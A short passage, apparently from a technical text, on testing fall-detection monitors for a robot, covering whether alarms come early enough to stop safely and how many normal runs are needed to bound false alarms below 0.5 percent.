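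The same runs could test the monitors. The most important measure is how often an alarm comes early enough for the robot to stop safely, because detecting a fall after it has begun may be too late. The experiment would also need many normal runs to measure false alarms. About 600 normal runs without a single alarm would show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 0.5 percent of such runs set one off.
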